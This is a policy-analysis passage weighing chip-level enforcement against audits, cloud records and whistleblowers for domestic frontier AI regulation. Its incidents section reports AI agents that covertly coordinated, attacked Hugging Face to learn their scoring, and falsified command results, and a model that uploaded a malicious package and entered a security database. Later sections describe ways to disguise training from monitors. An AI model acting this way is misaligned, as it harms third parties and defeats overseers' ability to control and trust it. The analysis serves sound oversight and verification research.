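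The three-point gap in July and the 18-point gap in December therefore can't be compared directly. But the December test is more relevant to a regulator, because it involves long, independent work, which is closer to what makes a model dangerous, and uses questions that developers haven't seen and can't prepare a model for. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Six to nine months is a reasonable working estimate for the end of 2026, but it covers only models that outsiders can test, not those that developers on either side use internally.

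Chip supply is the best reason to expect the lead to last. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former White House official Chris McGuire compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's. He concluded that Huawei would not match the H100, a 2022 chip, until late 2027, and that Nvidia's best chip that year would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. To equal Nvidia's total output in 2027, Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips, which he considered impossible.

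Chatham House doubts that chips will remain such a bottleneck, because better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and DeepSeek built a competitive model despite the export controls. This explains how Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier. It is weaker evidence that they will overtake companies with far more chips, because those companies can use the same algorithms once someone publishes them.

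### What chips would have shown in the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Domestic rules should be best placed to reduce this kind of risk, because these failures of control occurred at leading Western developers. The incidents are therefore a good test of what governed chips could add.

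The OpenAI case began on 8 July with a test of hacking skill. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a piece of software to break into. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

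A compute meter would have shown only ordinary inference, since an agent produces text whether it is attacking Hugging Face or working on its assigned task. The message board ran on ordinary servers, so the AI chips would have had no separate record of it.

Offline licensing would not have stopped the attack either. OpenAI was entitled to use its chips, so the chips' licences would have been valid, and a training licence would not have applied to a test. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May. A regulator that had licensed that training would have known how large the run was, but not that the agents were talking to each other.

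Governed chips could have helped the investigators in two ways. First, METR wanted to know which models took part, and these included an internal model that METR could not test for itself. Chips that attested which weights they were running could have confirmed OpenAI's answer. Second, METR depended on OpenAI for its evidence, mainly a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The first sets were incomplete, and the investigators went back twice as OpenAI supplied more. Signed compute totals might have shown sooner that transcripts were missing, if someone could separate the test from other work on the same chips.

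The chips would not have exposed the agents' attempts to falsify the record. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents altered the system that ran their commands and returned the results, so that it looked as if they had run a different command. The model received the false result as ordinary text, so even a perfect record of what the chip processed would have contained the false result.

Anthropic's incidents were much smaller. The assessment it published in September covers four incidents involving seven runs, each with a single copy of Claude working for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter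 a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Even if the longest run had eight chips to itself, it would use 0.0016% of a developer's fleet of 500,000 chips, far too little to stand out in a compute report. Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. It first reported three after reviewing 141,006 runs, and later found the fourth among transcripts its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a wider selection and found no others as serious.

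The measures that would have prevented the incidents were also in software. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A regulator that wanted to prevent a repeat should therefore require isolated test systems, several kinds of monitoring and access for outside investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what such investigators need to find out, including which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, neither of which can be determined from a compute total.

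Governed chips could still help indirectly if the incidents persuade governments to slow AI development, because the chips could help verify a limit on its pace. Anthropic says the incidents are one reason it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", which would give safety research time to keep up. There is some evidence that more safety work helps. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But Anthropic made that improvement without any agreed slowdown, and 30% is still a high rate.

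### Whether rules at home would cost the lead

One objection to limiting the pace of Western AI development is that China could catch up. Rules slow developers by taking up researchers' time, delaying training runs or restricting compute, and the Western lead may be only six to nine months. If a Chinese company then built the first truly dangerous system, Western rules would not apply to it, and the world would be more dangerous even though Western developers had become safer. Automated research strengthens this objection, because a developer that loses a month today may also lose the improvements its models would have made to their successors.

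A calculation with illustrative numbers shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose that only the first dangerous system matters, and that it arises in the West with probability 0.8 and in China with probability 0.2. If the risk from an unregulated Western developer is 1 and a Chinese developer is equally risky, total risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.

Now suppose that Western rules cut the risk from Western developers by a quarter, to 0.75, but slow them down enough to lower the probability that the West is first to 0.7. The total becomes:

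0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825

Risk falls by 17.5% even though China is more likely to be first. For example, a 10% risk of catastrophe would fall to 8.25%.

The result changes if Chinese developers are riskier than unregulated Western ones. If they are *k* times as risky, total risk is 0.8 + 0.2*k* without the rules and 0.525 + 0.3*k* with them. The two are equal when *k* is 2.75. Above that, the rules increase total risk, because the harm from a higher chance of a Chinese lead outweighs the benefit of safer Western developers.

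More generally, let *p* be the original probability that the West is first, *d* the amount by which the rules lower it, and *r* the fraction by which they cut Western risk. The break-even value is:

*k* = 1 + *r*(*p* − *d*) / *d*

| Cut in Western risk | Probability that the West is first | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | 2.75 |
| 25% | falls from 0.8 to 0.75 | 4.75 |
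| 25% | falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 1.75 |
| 10% | falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 25% | falls from 0.95 to 0.85 | 3.1 |

The result depends mostly on how much safety the rules achieve for each bit of the lead they give up, and little on the size of the original lead. Rules that slow developers down without making them much safer are the worst choice and do net harm even if Chinese developers are only twice as risky.

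People who disagree about domestic rules often disagree about *k*. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI would be equally disastrous wherever it arose will set *k* near 1. Someone who also fears the military and political power Beijing would gain from being first will set *k* much higher, and so may reject even fairly good rules.

There is little direct evidence about how careful Chinese developers would be with a dangerous system. Their habit of publishing weights suggests a high *k* for misuse, since anyone could then use the system, but is weaker evidence about accidents during development. In testimony to Congress, Chan argued that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, China may be less likely to build the first dangerous system, which is a reason to expect a smaller *d* rather than a smaller *k*.

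There are good reasons to think *d* could be small. McGuire's figures on chips suggest that Chinese companies would struggle to take the lead even if American ones slowed down a little. Chinese developers also learn from American models through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. 祁 reports that in February 2026 Anthropic linked about 24,000 accounts to teams at three Chinese companies, which had used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If Chinese progress depends partly on American models, slower progress in America would slow China too. But this argument becomes weaker if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, as they are now trying to do.

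How much a rule shortens the lead also depends on its type. A requirement to meter compute and report it should barely delay a training run, so *d* would be close to zero and the objection would be weak. If a licensing rule delayed each new model by a month, a developer that trained two models a year would lose a seven-month lead in three and a half years, assuming that Chinese developers kept up their pace. A regulator could avoid much of that delay by reviewing applications while the developer was still preparing the run. A cap on compute would shorten the lead the most, because its purpose is to slow developers down.

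The assumption that only the first dangerous system matters also favours the objection. It makes sense if the first such system either escapes control or gives its owner a decisive advantage. But if each developer's system carries its own risk, Chinese systems will eventually pose a risk whether or not the West has rules. Being first then matters less, and nearly all of the reduction in Western risk is a net gain.

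The calculation covers the effect of the rules as a whole, so only the improvement from adding governed chips should be attributed to the chips. Suppose rules enforced through ordinary audits and fines would cut Western risk by 20%, and adding governed chips would raise that to 25%. With the other numbers unchanged and *k* equal to 1, total risk would be 0.86 without the chips and 0.825 with them. The chips would account for 0.035 of the 0.175 total reduction, or one fifth. If audits and fines could achieve the full 25% by themselves, adding the chips would not reduce risk any further.

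## Whether ordinary enforcement would be enough

The strongest objection to chip-level enforcement against domestic developers is that the government can demand records of how much compute they have used and punish them for lying. OpenAI and Google can't ignore an American court the way a smuggler abroad can. A regulator with ordinary legal powers could inspect their data centres, subpoena their documents, question their engineers under oath and fine them. Prosecutors could charge executives who lied, since it is already a crime to make a false statement to a federal agency.

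A regulator would also have very few companies to watch. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that only a few companies will be capable of frontier training runs in the coming years, and only once or twice a year. Putting 20 full-time inspectors in each of five companies, at $400,000 a person, would cost $40 million a year. The regulator could begin as soon as it had the money and the legal powers, without waiting for new chips.

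A higher fine can also make up for a lower chance of detection. Suppose a hidden training run would be worth $1 billion to a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion. If audits would catch the developer half the time, the expected fine is $750 million, and the developer would still profit by cheating. Governed chips that raised the chance of detection to 80% would bring the expected fine to $1.2 billion, enough to deter a developer that cares only about money. But lawmakers could get the same expected fine by raising the maximum to 4.8%, which is far easier than redesigning a chip.

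SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter this developer even if detection were certain. A fine also comes too late if the hidden run produces a system that nobody can control, so a regulator sometimes needs to learn about such a run early.

Much of this ordinary enforcement does not yet exist in the United States. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with supervision by contract, but concedes that contracts will constrain only willing companies. A developer told to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The paper concludes that lasting oversight needs a statute with licences, compulsory reports and sanctions. This weakness barely strengthens the case for chips, because requiring developers to use governed chips would also take a statute.

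### What cloud companies and inspectors can find out

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) found that billing systems already record which chips a customer had and for how long, and that these records would be very hard or impossible for customers to alter. Cloud companies also monitor power and network traffic to keep their equipment working. A customer could disguise its power and traffic patterns, but doing so would probably slow its work.

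A cloud company's bill sets an upper limit on how much compute the customer used. For 50,000 H100s rented for 60 days, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The bill could be the same whether the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, which would just exceed SB 53's threshold, or at 30%, which would not. The company can probably tell a large training run from inference by the chips' pattern of activity, but it can't see the customer's code or data, so it doesn't know which model the chips are training or why.

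The records are also much less useful when the developer runs its own data centres, as Google does. The regulator can find out from sellers how many chips the developer bought, but has to rely on the developer's own logs to find out how the chips were used.

Identity checks are most useful for finding developers that the regulator has never heard of. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. In a version Ansari describes, the company counts each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold.

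A customer can evade such a scheme by splitting its work among cloud companies. At 40% of peak, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, so a company that warned at half the threshold would warn at about 3.5 million H100-hours. If the customer divided the run equally among four companies, each would see only 1.7 million. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend watching the rate of computation as well as the total. This would catch a customer that used the companies one after another. If it used all four at once, they would have to share information to detect the run.

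Power data offer a rough check on both rented and privately owned chips. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. That is over 900 times as much, so a developer could not hide it from the electricity company. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Power use also does not rise in proportion to computation, so it would be a poor way to tell 30% utilisation from 40%.

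Inspectors can count the chips in a building, check their serial numbers and see how they are connected. Ansari considers inspection usable today but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Inspectors also can't see what the chips were doing before a visit, except through logs that the developer keeps.

### Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a training run from planning to release and question engineers when a document makes no sense, but they still depend on the company for much of their evidence. For example, METR used an OpenAI model as a tool when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. The technology news site TNW (2026) pointed out that OpenAI supplied the tool, funded the investigation and was also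 its subject.

External auditors have a similar problem, and how much they can detect depends on their access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance:

| Level | What auditors do | What they could detect | What they would still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for weeks, with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
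| 2 | Spend months on documents, interviews, sample logs and compute records | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to models and compute accounts | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
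| 4 | Add hardware attestation, surprise inspections and destructive tests of sample chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be reached immediately. They thought the third might be reached in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

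The first two levels would miss a hidden training run, which is the violation that governed chips are best suited to reveal. The third level could catch a large hidden run without hardware attestation, which only the fourth level includes. But the third level needs reliable records of compute use, which governed chips could improve. The case for chips is therefore strongest when even a fairly small hidden run would be a serious violation, or when the auditors suspect that the company has tampered with the monitoring systems.

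Cost is not a good reason to prefer chips to auditors. AB 1 would require evaluators once a developer spends $100 million a year on frontier research. A $5 million annual audit would be 5% of that spending, and a far smaller percentage for the largest developers.

A secret training run also needs people, and any of them may report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that participants in a forbidden project may themselves fear the result, and that the possibility of a report discourages violations. If each person has an independent 5% chance of reporting the project, the chance of exposure is 92% for a team of 50 but only 23% for a team of five. As AI agents take over more of the research, a company may be able to keep the team small.

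People are more likely to report violations when the law protects them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that EU law protects people who report violations of the AI Act. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying people who disclose unaccounted compute. These rewards would target the same violation as a compute meter, and a government could offer them without changing any chips.

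### What California's system still lacks

California's SB 53 shows that much of the present weakness in enforcement is unrelated to hardware. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law requires no independent audits or real-time monitoring and creates no dedicated regulator. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without strong third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly flagrant cases.

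*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, takes a more favourable view. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Its recommendations show that verification is unfinished. California needs more capable organisations to evaluate models and assess companies, and enough information from companies about serious incidents. The state also has to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

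Governed chips would not provide evaluators or incident reports. They could help regulate automated research if the state limited the compute developers may use for it, as SB 27 would. California has begun to address the shortage of evaluators, but slowly. Under two laws the governor signed in September 2026, the state will set criteria for independent verifiers and has until January 2029 to open a register of auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

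Europe has made more progress. TNW reports that the AI Act's panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, can activate the European Commission's investigative powers by issuing an alert about a risky model. But *Regulating AI Agents* finds that nearly all supervision falls to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, because the public has so little information about these models. Both governments would probably gain more at first from hiring skilled investigators than from requiring new chips.

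### Ansari's ratings of ordinary tools and chips

Ansari's April 2026 paper is the most systematic comparison of ordinary tools with chip-level ones. It rates 20 mechanisms for readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and for how well they would suit four settings: domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own verification body, and self-regulation by industry. The table gives the domestic ratings for 15 of the mechanisms.

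| Mechanism | Readiness | Fit with domestic regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable | Strong |
| Classifying customers' work from usage patterns | Deployable if customers cooperate | Strong |
| Identity checks | Near-term | Strong |
| Limiting or closing cloud accounts | Deployable | Strong |
| Training licences | Deployable for reporting; enforcement by chips needs research | Strong |
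| Proving facts about a chip's work by attestation | Needs research | Strong |
| On-site inspection | Deployable | Applicable with caveats |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | Applicable with caveats |
| A tamper-proof processor that monitors the AI chip | Needs research | Applicable with caveats |
| Remote attestation tied to a licence | Near-term on commercial technology; a secure version needs research | Applicable with caveats |
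| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on it | Limited |
| Off-switches in chips | Needs research | Limited |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Needs research | Limited |
| Export controls | Deployable | Limited |
| Training that several parties must approve cryptographically | Speculative | Limited |

Ansari concludes that domestic regulation can work with tools that already exist or nearly do. Cloud records, identity checks, classification of customers' work and control of cloud accounts would be enough for the kind of reporting and licensing in the EU's AI Act and the revoked American order. Off-switches and on-chip meters matter more for a treaty, where a verification body can't rely on a national court.

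This supports the case for ordinary enforcement, but less decisively than it first appears. One of the six mechanisms with a strong domestic fit, attestation of a chip's work, is a chip-level mechanism. Ansari describes the best domestic tools as deployable or near-term, but the paper's readiness table lists this mechanism among those that need research.

The low rating for off-switches also partly conflicts with the high rating for training licences, because the licensing category includes chips that stop working when their licence expires, which is a kind of off-switch. The high rating makes most sense for a paper licence enforced by inspectors and courts.

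The lowest rating can mean that a mechanism is technically unsuitable or that something else hinders its adoption. For remote disablement, Ansari's main objection is that other countries would resent the power it gave to whoever controlled the chips. That objection is much weaker when a government regulates companies in its own territory. A better reason to doubt the value of a domestic off-switch is that a court can already order a developer to stop, and a cloud company can close the developer's account.

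All these ratings are Ansari's own judgement, based on published work. Ansari did not survey experts or commission an independent review of the technology, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings give a useful overview of the options, but they can't show whether a particular American developer would deceive a particular regulator.

### What chips could add for honest companies

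Governed chips have some benefits even when no one suspects the developer of fraud. An honest company may want to prove to a regulator, without showing its code, that it ran a safety test on a certain model. Heim and colleagues found that a cloud company could not verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data. Attestation could eventually confirm the result without revealing either. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the technology did not yet work across many AI chips at once, which makes it more suitable for a small test than for a frontier training run.

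Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. An AI developer could similarly let a few auditors read its code on its own premises. A regulator that can compel access could use this approach without waiting for chips, although chips would offer stronger secrecy.

A report signed by a chip is more useful to outsiders who don't trust the regulator. An American inspector's findings may satisfy the American government, but a rival company or an allied government may wonder whether politics influenced them. Either could check a chip's signature for itself. This helps honest developers most, because they have true claims to prove. But outsiders would still have to trust whoever makes the chips and certifies their keys. China might suspect that the American government could forge Nvidia's certificates,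 even if Britain accepted them.

Employees of an honest company can also break the rules. An engineer might run an unauthorised model at night, or a manager might understate a project's compute to avoid a review. Ordinary software logs would reveal most of this, unless the employee could edit them. In that case, a record signed by the chips would protect both the company and the public.

### What chips could add when a company lies

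Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Chips can monitor continuously, but so can a data centre's own software. The software's record is enough if the company is honest, so a chip's record is better only if someone might falsify the software's.

Companies have misled the public about risks before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, uses the example of the tobacco industry to argue for independent verification. A developer that wanted to hide a large training run would have to alter its logs, lie to the auditors about its power use and keep its engineers quiet. If its chips signed their own totals, it would also have to defeat the security of thousands of chips or run the work on chips that the regulator didn't know about.

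Ansari expects commercial companies to attack mostly firmware and licensing software, which existing methods such as secure boot can protect. That may underestimate frontier developers, some of which employ chip designers. Google is a particularly difficult case because it designs its own TPUs. If it also controlled the keys used to approve their firmware, the regulator would depend on the company it was checking.

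Undeclared chips are a more basic gap in chip monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists chip monitoring as a way to check declared chips, and whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence and search warrants as ways to find covert projects. A company willing to lie about its training might also lie about how many chips it owns, so the regulator would need ordinary investigators even if it could monitor every declared chip perfectly.

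### A test for adding chips

A regulator should add a chip-level mechanism to a rule only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. **Does the rule concern an amount of compute?** Chips can count operations, but they can't judge a safety plan.
2. **Does the developer have a reason to misreport that amount?** The reason matters even if the developer is honest, because outsiders can't tell.
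3. **Would other evidence fail to reveal a false report?** The comparison should be with good audits, cloud records and protected whistleblowers, including any that the government could set up sooner than it could get new chips.
4. **Will enough governed chips be in use in time?** A meter on a tenth of a developer's chips leaves the rest free for a hidden run.

The largest developers are too far above SB 53's compute threshold to gain from understating their compute. A company that has only just passed AB 1's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP has a reason to understate its compute, but if it rents all its chips from one cloud company, the bills and usage data will probably expose a false total.

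SB 27 comes closer to justifying enforcement through chips, because it caps an amount and gives developers a reason to misreport it. Auditors might miss a developer moving a few per cent of its compute from one purpose to another, but a meter that recorded only total compute would miss it too. The state would also have to wait for enough governed chips, while embedded evaluators could start much sooner.

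Chips are better suited to enforcing a limit on the size of a single training run, especially when the developer owns its data centres and no cloud company keeps a separate record. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10^27 would have a strong reason to understate its total by a sixth, and power data would probably be too rough to show the difference. Auditors with full access to the logs might detect the understatement, so the regulator should try audits first. If auditors couldn't establish the total without trusting records that the developer could alter, signed counts from the chips would be worth requiring.

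## Checking compute reports against the chips

A signed count covers one chip, while a compute report covers everything a developer's chips did in a month or a quarter. To check a report, a regulator would:

1. list the developer's chips, and compare the list with the records of chip sellers and cloud companies;
2. calculate the most computation those chips could have done in the period;
3. measure how much they actually did;
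4. divide that total between training, research and serving customers, and check each part against separate records;
5. investigate whatever doesn't add up.

This procedure can't reveal chips that the developer left off the list, which inspectors would have to find by other means.

### How much a fleet can compute

The ceiling and the actual total both come from the hardware formula that the European Commission lets developers use:

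compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds in use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies do this calculation for each customer and submit the totals twice a year to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to accredited auditors. A regulator could ask a frontier developer for the same calculation, covering the chips it owns and the chips it rents.

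A developer with 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, could do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a 30-day month (about 2.6 million seconds) at full speed, or about 10^26 at 40% utilisation. If it put 10% of the latter total in the wrong category, it would hide about 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run at the EU's threshold, and it could do the same the next month.

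Newer chips make the accounting harder. Nvidia says its Rubin generation is in full production, and the GPU-rental company Spheron reproduces Nvidia's figures for Rubin's peak speeds. These speeds depend on the number format, because a chip calculates faster but less precisely when it uses fewer bits for each number.

| Chip and number format | Peak FLOP per second | 100,000 chips for 30 days at 40% | Part of the fleet that could do 10^25 FLOP in that time |
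|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class, 16-bit | 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 9.6% |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 2.4% |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 0.55% |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 0.28% |

Using 8-bit numbers, about 550 Rubin chips, which would fill fewer than eight of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. To notice such a run from the totals, a regulator would need accounts accurate to within about 0.5%, whereas 10% would almost be enough for the older fleet. The regulator would also need to know the number format, because at the same utilisation a Rubin chip does more than four times as many operations in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

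The developer and the regulator must also count the same thing. In training, each piece of text passes forward through the model and then backward, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation. Developers often repeat the forward pass to save memory. The chip then does four units of work for every three that the model's design requires, so a meter would read 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that an honest developer calculates as 10^26. The European Commission accepts either method, but a regulator that wanted to compare meter readings with reports would have to choose one.

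### Counters and meters on the chip

Utilisation is the only one of the formula's four quantities that a regulator can't get from a list of chips, a specification sheet and a calendar.

Nvidia's chips already contain some of the instruments needed for these checks. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for power, floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on the chip's data links. Collecting the simplest readings adds no overhead. One of them is also called utilisation, but it measures the percentage of time the chip was busy, and a chip can be busy all day at 40% of its peak speed. Detailed profiling is much less practical. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite a method that used Nvidia's profiling tool and increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

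Counter readings are weak evidence because they pass through a computer the developer controls. A circuit on the chip counts events, firmware reads the total, and a driver on the host computer passes it to whatever program asked for it. The developer controls both the host computer and the program. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that the developer could invent readings, or record them during an authorised job and replay them during a hidden one. Access through firmware makes this worse, because engineers want to pause or reset counters while debugging, and an interface that allows this is no use for an audit.

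Rahman and Tajdari specify three protections that would make the readings trustworthy. The monitoring program has to receive the readings by a path the developer can't alter. The chip has to sign them, with the same safeguard against replay as in attestation. Secure boot has to cover the monitoring program, or the developer could replace it with one that reports every job as harmless. Nvidia's chips have the foundations for all three, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that neither the protected path nor the attested monitoring firmware exists yet.

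With those protections, metering would be simple. Each chip would keep a running total of its work that nobody could reset. If it signed the total on 1 June and again on 1 July, the difference would be the work it did in June, even if a report in between was missed.

Purpose-built meters would be harder to cheat. Ansari describes two designs. In one, the designer scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The circuits count down an allowance. In a licensing scheme, they could stop the chip when the allowance runs out, but a regulator could use the count alone. An attacker would have to defeat a great many circuits, though no sealed case protects them.

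The other design, called FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. All instructions and data pass through this processor, so it can count operations without counting the same work twice. A single processor is easier to seal than thousands of scattered circuits, but one successful attack defeats it. Ansari found no published estimate of how much FlexHEG would slow the chip, and no working prototype of any on-chip meter built for governance.

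Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and reserving sealed processors for international agreements. Adapted counters would add little to a cooperative company's own logs. But they need little or no new silicon, so they are a sensible first step if Nvidia signs the metering firmware and inspectors sometimes take a chip away to examine it.

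### Recognising training from physical signs

A count of operations doesn't show whether a chip was training a model or running one, but training has physical signs. It takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text. The chip also updates the model's weights at the end of every training step, which briefly changes its power and memory use.

Software can learn to recognise such signs from labelled examples. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The data came from a computing centre whose users had no reason to disguise their work. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic test against deliberate disguise, but several researchers have since run one.

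Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to detect AI training from nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to catch them. It reached 98.2% accuracy overall. When someone who had studied how an earlier version worked devised new disguises, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the training. It caught at least 99.6% when the disguises spread training over several chips in a server, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips.

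The classifier also mislabeled other work as training about 3% of the time. If 100,000 chips were serving customers, a single round of readings would produce roughly 3,000 false alarms. A regulator could use such a classifier to decide where to send inspectors, but not to prove a violation.

These results assume that the readings are genuine. A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem because its signal never passes through the developer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of recording, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not among the examples it learned from. They also tested ways to disguise training. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with brief updates to a small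 set of added weights. The detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, but rose to at least 98% when they added a rule for detecting the dip in power during an update. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method by recording only the work that the operator had declared and raising an alarm at anything different, so the monitor needed no examples of cheating. In the main test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

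The monitor failed when training contaminated the original recordings. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level made it miss one kind of hidden training completely, and nothing indicated that it had failed. A developer that secretly trained for a minute and a half during the recording could therefore hide that kind of training for as long as the regulator used the recording. The tests also used only one chip and a very small model. Frontier developers change their software often, and the regulator would have to supervise a new recording whenever the declared work changed much.

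A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Training steps alternate between heavy calculation and a pause in which the chips exchange results, often about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% rate of false alarms. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, varying the work this much also meant training needed 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. At that rate, a developer hiding a run that would normally take 10^25 FLOP would have to hide between 1.9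 × 10^25 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real data centre.

Power is much worse evidence of how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. The developer can run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hid work equal to 41% of the machine's full capacity. For the fleet of 100,000 H100-class chips, that would be about 10^26 FLOP a month. If the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose the other restrictions they considered, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9%. That would still be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month, above the EU threshold.

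Domestic frontier developers train models lawfully, so a classifier that detects training at a developer's main training site would not indicate a violation. Classifiers are more useful at data centres that the developer has declared as serving customers only. A regulator could therefore ask developers to assign each cluster a purpose, even though they like to move work between clusters to keep every chip busy.

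Job size can't replace a classifier for identifying training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers identifying training by its use of thousands of chips for days, but rates the method poorly because an operator that controls the whole data centre can split a large job into small ones that look innocent. A domestic developer that owns its data centre could do the same.

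### Attesting a whole cluster

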